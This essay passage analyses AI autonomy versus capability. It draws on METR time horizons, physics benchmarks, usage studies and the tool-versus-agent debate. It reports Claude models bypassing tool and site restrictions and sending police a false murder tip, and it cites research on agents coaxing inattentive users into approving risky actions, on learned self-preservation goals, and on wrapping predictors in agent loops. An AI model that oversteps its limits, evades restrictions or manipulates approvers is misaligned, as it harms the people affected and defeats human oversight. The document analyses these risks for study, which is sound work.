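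The C levels rate a system's ability to plan and work alone, not its skill at a particular task. A protein-structure predictor would probably be at C1, since it recognises patterns and returns a result when someone calls it. A mediocre office assistant that can plan its own work would be two or three levels higher. ExxonMobil therefore separates permission from this ability, not from capability in general.

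The cap also connects the two scales. Five levels of capability and five of permission give 25 combinations. The cap rules out the ten in which a system has more permission than its capability level supports, leaving 15.

As a safety rule, this is mostly sensible. It also excludes some pointless combinations, such as giving a system permission to take actions it can't take. But the rule is too strict for simple machines in simple jobs. A thermostat, which is at C1 if it has a level at all, could have no more than A1 and would have to wait for a person to call it, though it can safely run unattended all winter. Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system may get more freedom than a more capable one if its scope is narrow, but the less capable system still can't exceed its own cap.

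The excluded combinations can also exist outside ExxonMobil. Another company might let a C2 adviser make decisions by itself, perhaps because it never assessed what the adviser could do. If an accident followed, investigators would need to record both levels, including the one the framework excludes.

### Oversight and reach

Public offices and other regulated organisations have to explain their decisions and correct their mistakes. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, address this by rating human oversight separately from how far an agent's actions reach. They adapt the five user roles from Feng and colleagues for oversight and add five levels of reach, which they also call agency:

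1. The agent works only with material that someone supplies.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as one that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but can't change them.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as adding a draft note to a case file.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments or final submissions.

This scale treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. Whether an official has to approve a payment concerns autonomy, while how hard it is to get the money back depends on the payment. ExxonMobil's A3 level mixes the two, because it requires an agent's actions to have human approval, be reversible or have some other protection.

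Safin and Balta describe four contrasting designs:

| | Limited reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | Summarises text that a person pastes in | Updates official records when a person triggers each step |
| **High autonomy** | Scans new laws and posts briefings for staff | Files contracts from start to finish |

They see little practical value in the design that only summarises pasted text. The agent that updates records is useful and fairly safe because a person directs it, and the agent that scans laws is safe because it can't alter official records. The agent that files contracts could save the most work, but technical errors and legal requirements make it the hardest to deploy.

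Although all four designs are possible, Safin and Balta don't think developers should choose autonomy and reach independently. As an agent becomes more autonomous, people have fewer chances to correct its errors, so its reach has to shrink to what it can handle reliably. They sketch this trade-off as a set of curves but don't give a formula for it.

A better model makes fewer errors, so a task that needed human approval with a weaker model may be safe without it. In one example, a public organisation uses agents to send incoming documents to the right department. Its designers considered having an expert approve every item. As the classifier became more accurate, they left out this step and sent an item to an expert only when the classifier's confidence was low.

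The designers could have kept the approval step, so their system supports the view that autonomy is a design decision. But they dropped the step because the system had improved. Autonomy can be set separately from ability and still tend to rise with it. We would need data on how people use AI systems to know whether they generally give better ones more autonomy.

Safin and Balta also treat handing a sub-task from a person to a specialised AI agent as an increase in autonomy. This partly fixes the problem with AI users in the original five roles. If an AI agent takes over a check that an official used to make, the system becomes more autonomous even though the number of checks is the same.

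### What happens when a restriction fails?

A developer can choose how much autonomy an agent is permitted, but this limits the agent only if the restriction holds. If the restriction fails, the agent can exercise more autonomy than it is permitted without anyone changing a setting.

Approval steps can fail because someone who approves hundreds of routine actions may stop reading them. Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually getting a disengaged user to approve risky actions. The agent would still be at Level 4 on paper, though the user would in practice have become an observer. Feng and colleagues also warn that a safety test may rate an agent as less dangerous because it can't earn money by itself, even though it could with one click of approval.

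Other restrictions depend on the agent's own judgment. Safin and Balta recommend that an agent hand a case to a person when it isn't confident of its answer. This saves the person from checking everything, but it doesn't help if the agent is confidently wrong. A fixed checkpoint is safer in this respect because it stops the work whether or not the agent sees a problem.

Safin and Balta put more trust in limits built into the tools, which they call "tool fencing". A search tool might cover only one collection of documents, for example. The tool rejects any request outside its limits, so the restriction doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

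Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) suggests that even these limits may not be enough. The company found that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In some cases a model worked around a restriction to reach data, and in others it bypassed limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. A tool can enforce its rules as written and still leave open a route its designer overlooked.

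Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than some earlier incidents, though one model sent police a false tip about a murder (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026).

When the Level 2 agent in Feng and colleagues' research example met a paywall, it told its user and waited for a decision. A Level 5 agent is supposed to keep trying until it has solved or avoided whatever blocks it. This persistence is useful when nobody is around to help, but it can lead the agent to bypass an obstacle that someone put there on purpose. An instruction to keep going therefore needs to specify which obstacles the agent should leave alone.

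The incidents show that a design decision about autonomy can fail to control what the system does. They don't refute the claim that autonomy is a design decision, since nobody designed Claude to take these actions. Ability probably matters too, because working around a restriction takes some skill. A restriction that stops a weak agent may not stop a more capable one, so developers may have to strengthen it just to keep exercised autonomy where it was. Anthropic's cases don't show how strong this effect is, because they don't include a controlled comparison between weaker and stronger models.

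Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The suspension will last until the company is confident it can monitor and control its agents, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic also acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

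The suspension stops Claude models from reaching live websites during these tests, but they know as much and can plan as well as before. This is good evidence that autonomy and ability can be set separately in practice. Anthropic could limit what Claude's mistakes affected without making Claude less capable or waiting for better training.

However, testing Claude without access to the live web will probably reveal less about how it behaves there. The restriction also applies only to evaluations, while Anthropic's report covers internal use too.

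Limits on access can fail too. In the four earlier incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An inspector assessing an agent's autonomy should therefore ask what enforces each limit and whether anyone has tested it.

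## Do the three rise together in practice?

Developers can set autonomy separately from ability, but the two might still rise together. If they nearly always do, a single scale of levels loses little information. Testers can set tasks to find out whether a model that gains skill also gains breadth and the ability to work alone. Only records of use can show whether people then let the better model do more by itself.

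### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much AI can do unaided. It is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The agent then attempts each task six times with no help. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

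A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. The horizon for GPT-5, a model from 2025, was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An agent can't raise its time horizon by doing more small jobs. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. An agent needs the skill to make each fix and the persistence to keep track of what it has already tried. If it fails, the time horizon doesn't show which one it lacked. METR (2026) calls what it measures "autonomous capabilities".

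Skill and persistence are hard to separate because an agent that makes fewer mistakes per step can also finish longer tasks. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, the chance of finishing *n* steps is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to a half at roughly *n* = 0.69/*e*. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% therefore doubles the length of task the agent can finish half the time, from about 69 steps to 138, even if it is no better at planning. An agent that still makes mistakes on 1% of steps but corrects half of them gains just as much.

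Real tasks are messier, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the time horizon, gives a similar explanation. It attributes the rise in time horizons mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it had reached up to 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR needed new, harder tasks to measure this because only 31 of the 228 tasks in its earlier set would take a person eight hours or more, and it considered any result above 16 hours from that set unreliable.

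The rate of increase is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's trend with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

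Equal multiples of time aren't equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### How far do the gains spread?

METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a long time horizon isn't evidence of generality. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, using less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends there but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Even with a hundredfold difference, a model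 with a 27-hour horizon in software would have a 16-minute horizon in another area.

Skill and breadth rise together in the sense that AI is improving at most tasks. This trend is more useful to a forecaster than to an inspector, who has to know what one model can do today.

The November update also included work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but clearly from a lower starting level.

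The unevenness appears within a single company's work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks assigned by its staff. In October, agents working unaided completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, refers to this serving work as "core software engineering".

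Watching a training run overnight and writing code to serve a model are both part of AI research, and a scale with only "narrow" and "general" would probably not separate them. They may also need different mixtures of skill and persistence. Someone watching the run has to stay alert for hours but may have little to work out. The serving code has to be fast and correct, which is harder even if the job is short.

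The 46% figure depends partly on which jobs researchers choose to delegate. The success rate will understate the improvement if they hand over harder jobs as they come to trust the agents, and overstate it if they learn to avoid jobs that agents do badly. OpenAI's earlier study, from September, was further limited because the company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

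In-house results also look much weaker than benchmark results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two at 80% success instead of 50%. Naam estimates that benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam converts scores on a general capability index into METR horizons. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

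Still, a large gap is plausible. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas office work tends to depend on conversations people only partly remember and colleagues who aren't always available. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Physics problems to order

A model can be extremely skilled and still depend on people for direction. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from experts, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. They asked for problems with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less without AI, but a physicist from a neighbouring speciality would take much longer.

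One problem concerns a black hole stretched into a string. The solver must find a paper on a similar case in five-dimensional spacetime, adapt its equations to four dimensions, write a program to solve them, and interpret the result. One of the original paper's authors took about a day to do this. Two of the weaker models found the right formulas but used the five-dimensional versions unchanged.

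GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of $2.33. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. They ran the whole set only once per agent, so another run might give a slightly different score.

That shows superb capability and, within theoretical physics, great breadth, since no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. Chandra and colleagues say the agents worked "autonomously", by which they mean without hints. Astra searched the literature, wrote programs and decided when it had finished, so it did work autonomously on tasks that would take an expert up to a day. But people chose every question and made sure it had a definite answer.

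Choosing the question is a large part of physics. Chandra and colleagues report that current agents have poor taste in problems, dwelling on details that people find uninteresting, and aren't good at switching to a simpler problem when the original is too hard. They acknowledge that they base this on experience and conversations rather than measurement. If they are right, Astra lacks some self-directedness that changing its permissions would not supply. Even if a physicist let it pursue whatever it liked, it might choose an uninteresting problem.

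OpenAI's researchers use agents in much the same way. Between January and August 2026, they used agents more for every type of research activity, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents produced.

### Do people give better models more freedom?

AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI handled only about one change in eight by itself, far fewer than someone might guess from knowing only that it wrote most of the code.

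The 88% measures more than permission. An engineer may step in because the model is stuck, which is a limit on its ability, but she may also do so only because company rules require it or she has a better idea.

At OpenAI, the autonomy that agents exercise has plainly grown. Before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and more researchers were running four or more agents at once. Nobody can check every action of four agents, so some of this work must have gone unwatched while it happened. The agents also became more successful at tasks of several different lengths, so ability and autonomy rose together. But OpenAI had more computing power too, and more agents running doesn't mean that any one of them has more freedom.

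The most direct evidence on permission comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other developers built on Claude. The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted under a minute, but the longest stretches, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

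The length rose smoothly across Anthropic's model releases. If better models were the main cause, it should have jumped with each release. Anthropic concluded that improved ability wasn't the only cause. Users may have grown more trusting or started setting bigger jobs, and the product improved. Anthropic also concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

The gap between what Claude could do and what it was left to do is smaller than it looks, though. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, but that is based on how long tasks take people, and METR finds that agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. A model five times faster would need only about an hour. The longest stretches Claude worked on its own weren't far below this, but the median stretch was much shorter.

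Running time is a poor measure of ability because it can depend on the effort setting. In *FrontierPhysics: Evaluating Agents for End-to-End Physics Research* (2026), the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran for 25 minutes on average at one effort setting and 58 minutes at the highest.

Automatic approval is a better measure of permission. Its use doubles as people gain experience with Claude Code, which looks like growing trust in a model whose ability hadn't necessarily changed. The increase might also occur because people who dislike supervising an agent are more likely to keep using it. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to have gone from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong.

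Some of Anthropic's evidence does link ability with autonomy. When its own staff used Claude Code, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits the idea that capability "unlocks" autonomy, since people have fewer reasons to step in when an agent is more reliable. But these users build the product, and they may have become better at writing instructions over the same months.

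The study covers one company's models, mostly in programming, where a user can test the result and undo a bad change. It can't show whether a hospital or a bank would relax its supervision as quickly. It is also ten months old, and the best models have improved a lot since.

Greater ability can even lead people to restrict a model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI required its researchers to run the Astra model in more secure environments because preliminary evidence suggested it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. Most of the freed computing power went to other models.

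### Why leading models may give the wrong impression

Skill, breadth and the ability to work alone have mostly risen together in leading models since 2025. This might be due to the nature of AI or to which systems companies choose to build.

METR mostly tests general-purpose models that developers hope to use as agents, so its sample would never include a protein-structure predictor. Capability, generality and autonomy might therefore appear to rise together in METR's results even if they don't across AI systems as a whole.

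Training choices also affect whether the three rise together. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and maths, and Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. A company that trains its models on long programming jobs will improve both skill and persistence, because the training rewards both. Companies have a commercial reason to train this way, since customers pay for finished work. Training only on hard questions with short answers might instead produce a model that reasons brilliantly but loses track of projects that last more than a day.

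Almost everything about AI has increased since 2025, including skill, running time, spending and the number of users, so any two of these will be correlated over the period even if neither affects the other. Comparing models released in the same month would be more informative than comparing models across time, because it would show whether the more skilled ones also work alone for longer.

I expect part of the link between skill and persistence to remain despite all this, because an agent that makes errors less often can finish longer tasks. Skill has no similar mathematical link to what an agent is permitted to do.

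### A comparison that would separate them

Testers could settle much of this with an experiment. They could, for example, give three models of different ability the same tasks and tools under three levels of permission: a person approves every action, a person approves only the plan, or nobody approves anything. They would randomly assign tasks and supervisors to the nine combinations.

Comparing one model across the three levels would isolate the effect of permission, and comparing the three models at one level would isolate the effect of ability. The testers would also have to log the reason each time an agent stopped.

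*TheoPhysEval* already contains part of such an experiment. It tested five agents with and without web search and gave them no human help, varying the model and the access while keeping permission fixed.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 27 | 25 |
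| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 | 26 |

All five agents had the same permission to work alone, so a scale of permitted autonomy would put them on the same level, but the best solved more than twice as many problems as the worst. The models don't account for the whole gap, because the agents also ran in different software. Changing the agents' access made little difference, apparently because the models had memorised much of the physics literature.

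The missing part is a change in how much the agent is permitted to do without a human. Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation would supply some of this, because testers add human involvement until the agent passes. But testing stops once it does, so a strong agent that passes alone is never tested with supervision, and the evaluation can't show whether supervision would have helped.

Supervision may help less as models improve. Suppose approving every action raises a weak model's success rate from 40% to 70%, but a strong model's only from 88% to 90%. Users would then have good reason to let the strong model act without approval, at least where mistakes do little harm. Ability and the autonomy users allow would rise together because users chose to supervise less, and they could still choose differently for a job where the remaining mistakes were serious.

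A final round could test that choice directly by having the supervisors set the level of permission themselves, without knowing which model they had. If they gave the stronger model more freedom before learning its name, they would be responding to the quality of its work, and if they did so only afterwards, to its reputation.

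## Must a highly capable system be an autonomous one?

Leading models have become more skilled and better at working alone, and people have let them work unsupervised for longer. Some writers think this was bound to happen, while others think a company could build an AI that outperforms any expert and still only answers questions. The two groups often argue about different claims, because "a highly capable system must be autonomous" can mean at least four things.

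| Reading of "must" | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Acting alone is part of being highly capable | One highly capable system that doesn't act alone |
| Training | The training that makes a system capable also gives it goals | A highly capable system whose training gave it none |
| Small change | Anyone who has a capable tool can easily turn it into an agent | A capable tool that is hard to convert |
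| Market | Buyers and rivals reward agents | Tools that keep their customers when agents are on sale |

A highly capable system is not autonomous by definition. AlphaFold outperforms top scientists at its task but runs only on request. Capability would imply autonomy only if "capable" meant able to finish long jobs alone, and even then a system with that ability might never have permission to use it.

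AlphaFold is narrow, though, and most of the argument is about systems that are both capable and general.

### Google Maps and its second step

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that even a very general AI could remain a tool. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that he thought assumed advanced AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument.

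Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would best serve some aim, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains its calculation to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have listed its top answers with their scores.

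If programmers can separate scoring possible actions from the step that follows, they can choose whether the software reports the best action or takes it. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all modern software, so he expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default. He was less confident that intelligence always involves scoring actions before taking any.

*Tools versus agents*, an early response, illustrates the benefit of tool AI with the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. If it is a tool, a person sees both plans before anyone acts on either.

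Karnofsky also considered the objection that a tool needs good data, and that collecting data is an action. He replied that the tool could tell its user what data to collect and why. People could later let it collect data without approval in ways that had proved safe.

Others had told him that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He replied that the remedy would then be security measures against reckless programmers. Their objection belongs to the market reading because it is about what people will choose. It would not apply if tools were impossible, because people would then have no alternative to agents.

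### What a good planner needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, answering for the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), argued that a tool able to make excellent plans would need almost everything an agent needs. It would have to model the world, work out what its user wants, find good plans without checking every possible one, and explain them.

Finding good plans can be very hard, as Yudkowsky illustrates with the Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that improved on this would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

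The explaining step has dangers too. If the system picks explanations according to how good its user thinks the outcome is, it might make a false prediction that leads to an outcome the user likes. If it aims to make the user happy, it might talk the user into taking drugs. Some answers would be impossible to check, such as a DNA sequence that supposedly codes for a cancer-curing protein.

These are good reasons to doubt that a person's approval makes a planner safe. They also suggest that an excellent planner would have much of an agent's ability. But they don't show that anyone has to let it act. Yudkowsky accepted that a planning tool might turn out to be the right design, but objected that Karnofsky had treated that choice as obvious and simple.

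He had a stronger case about existing software, most of which acts without asking anyone for approval. For example, a computer reallocates memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture automatically. People leave such decisions to machines because consulting a person would take more effort than the advice was worth.

### Services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how AI could be general without being one big agent. It would be a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job such as translating a text or designing a part. The collection as a whole would be general, and would include services that develop new services. Agents would be only one kind of product it could supply.

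Drexler uses language translation as his example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe. A translation system might need broad knowledge of the world to choose the right word, but its task would still be to translate. He also thinks many specialised systems could speed up AI research without any single agent rewriting itself.

Drexler also responds to Yudkowsky's worry about manipulative advice, arguing that advice can be excellent without being designed to win acceptance. If developers reward an AI investment adviser whenever its clients' savings grow, it may learn to frighten clients into the right trades. Frightening them doesn't improve its score if developers reward it only for correctly forecasting what each trade would earn. Drexler admits that competition may still favour AI that produces perversely appealing messages.

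Drexler claims that general agents offer "no compelling value" beyond what services provide, and that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. The best-known argument for the opposite view is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Branwen first argues that agents are worth more because people want results. Someone who asks Google Maps for directions wants to arrive, and would rather not do the driving. Having a person approve each step also slows the work down. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

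As AI improves, waiting for human approval takes up a larger share of the time needed to finish a job. Suppose an AI takes 60 minutes to do a job and a person takes 10 minutes to approve it. Removing the approval step saves 10 minutes out of 70, or 14%. If the next model does the job in six minutes, removing that step saves 10 minutes out of 16, or 63%. Greater capability therefore gives companies a reason to permit more autonomy, even if errors are no less common.

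People may also stop adding anything useful to a system's work. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the human players mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. Branwen writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

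Chess players lose only a game when they skip a useful review, but a company might lose much more. Suppose a review costs $20 and catches a mistake once in every 100 jobs. If each mistake would cost $1,000, the review prevents an average loss of $10 per job and isn't worth its price. If each mistake would cost $100,000, it prevents an average loss of $1,000 per job. With a better model that made a tenth as many mistakes, the review would still prevent an average loss of $100 per job, which is more than its price.

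The pressure to remove people is strongest where mistakes do little harm, or where the harm falls on someone else. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure never to go away. This is a strong argument that markets will favor systems that work without people in fast, competitive fields. Drexler's claim that oversight adds value is more plausible for a company that designs bridges than for one that trades shares in milliseconds.

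### Do agents learn better?

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because learning involves choices and a system that makes them well learns more. These choices arise at several stages:

1. While working on a question, a neural network can choose which parts of the input to examine closely and how long to keep going.
2. During training, it can choose which examples to study and how much to change after each.
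3. When it needs more data, it can ask for the examples that would teach it most.
4. One AI system can choose the design of another.
5. A system that acts in the outside world can run experiments and learn from the results.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the amount needed. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which a glue melts, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing at random temperatures would take about 1,000 tests. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, she halves that range each time and needs only ten tests.

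Sometimes there is little useful data until a system acts. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip a cup, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. The arm has to try something, see what happened and try a better version. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, which took it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that human players had never tried.

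Branwen adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always match a tool by only answering, and it can act whenever acting helps. Branwen acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act.

Even with that assumption, the proof doesn't show how far behind the best tool would be. For many jobs the gap might not matter. In *TheoPhysEval*, for example, GPT-6 Astra did almost as well without web search as with it. (It could still write and run programs in both cases.)

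Most of Branwen's list is also compatible with Karnofsky's idea of a tool. A network that chooses which part of an X-ray to examine is still a tool if it only reports what it finds. AlphaGo played against itself on a simulated board. Only the last item on the list requires access to the outside world, and a person could approve each experiment. Approval would take time, so the argument about markets applies here too.

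The robot arm is a harder case, because nobody will approve each of the 100,000 attempts it makes while learning to grip a cup. Developers could let the system act freely in a simulation during training, then restrict it to giving advice. Whether this is safe depends on what the system learned through trial and error.

### Goals that nobody chose

On the training reading, a highly capable system may well have learned to pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways current training methods could cause this. Reinforcement learning rewards actions that score well, so a system may learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. A system trained to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation.

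However, Bengio and colleagues think a different kind of training could avoid both problems. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it.

Bengio and colleagues base their case on dividing agency into three parts. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system, or roughly its access. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, all else being equal. They argue that the kinds of loss of control they fear require a system with all three. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only affordance would be reporting probabilities.

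Goal-directedness differs from autonomy. Bengio and colleagues count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but it may not make a move until someone starts a game. The two are connected because a system with its own goals might exercise more autonomy than people permit.

### How Scientist AI would work

The design has two components. A world model uses the data to generate theories about what causes what. An inference machine then uses these theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

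The system doesn't settle on its favourite theory. It weights each one by how well it fits the data and how simple it is:

weight of a theory ∝ (probability of the data if the theory is true) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

The probability of an answer is the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Suppose two equally simple theories fit the data equally well, but one predicts that a new drug will poison a patient and the other predicts that it won't. Scientist AI should report a 50% chance of harm. An ordinary neural network might learn only one of the theories and give its prediction with unjustified certainty.

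The preference for short theories is also supposed to discourage hidden agendas. A theory with ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing a secret aim would get 1/1,024 of the weight of an otherwise equal theory without them.

Developers would train the system on a fixed collection of data and would not reward it for anything that happened in the world after it gave an answer. They would also teach it to distinguish "someone wrote that this is true" from "this is true", so it would learn why people make claims without copying their motives. It would keep no memory between questions. For sensitive questions, users could ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which would remove any benefit from steering the reader.

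Bengio and colleagues think a highly capable system without autonomy could still be useful. It could suggest which experiments would best distinguish between rival theories, leaving people to run them. It could also act as a guardrail on an agent, blocking any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a set limit.

Scientist AI's proposers admit that asking it for plans of action could bring back some of the dangers, and that researchers have tried its methods only on theories in particular subjects that are short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models to handle. So in 2025, Scientist AI was an argument that a capable system without goals is possible, and it had not been demonstrated in a large system.

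### What LawZero has built since

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). LawZero's main theoretical result so far is a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which it announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026).

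The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, the part that estimates probabilities. To get a harmful action past the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that such patterns are rare among the networks that training starts from, and that training does not reward them. The proof's assumptions are about how training behaves, and someone would have to check them on a real system.

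Any agency the system needs comes from a separate part called the scaffold. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the consequences.

This arrangement moves some difficult choices out of the Predictor but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail. A published forecast of failure might come true because it leads customers to withdraw their money, but a reassuring forecast might also come true. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that in LawZero's design, the scaffold chooses between such answers. Bengio's team wants the scaffold to follow criteria that people have written in advance and can audit.

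The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate product is a guardrail for other companies' existing models. One of its staff said that "maybe at the end" LawZero would have a completely new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude. The most ambitious attempt at a counterexample to the training reading is therefore unfinished.

### A loop around a predictor

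A finished Scientist AI would refute the training reading, but it could still become an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how:

1. Ask the system what an agent would do next to achieve some goal.
2. Have another program carry out the answer.
3. Add what happened to the next question, and repeat.

The system in the middle only answers questions, but the whole arrangement pursues a goal. As one commenter on Karnofsky's argument wrote, "Tools can be used to build agents." The same arrangement works with a language model that has learned only to continue text. Branwen had considered the idea of an agent hidden in a predictor mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a text predictor from 2020, proved good at imitating agents.

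This is a strong argument for the small-change reading, and the other side concedes most of it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that its guarantees don't stop anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent. Bengio and colleagues would add a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers. Since a bad actor could remove that copy, they also call for security measures and laws.

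The argument that a few lines of code can turn a tool into an agent assumes that ability and autonomy are separate, since the code doesn't improve the model. If so, deleting those lines turns the agent back into a tool. The change may be easy, but that doesn't make it inevitable.

The change also isn't always small. Someone has to give the loop access to something, such as a bank account or a laboratory. The model must also make few uncorrected mistakes, or the system will be autonomous but fail at long tasks.

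### Aguirre's three overlapping properties

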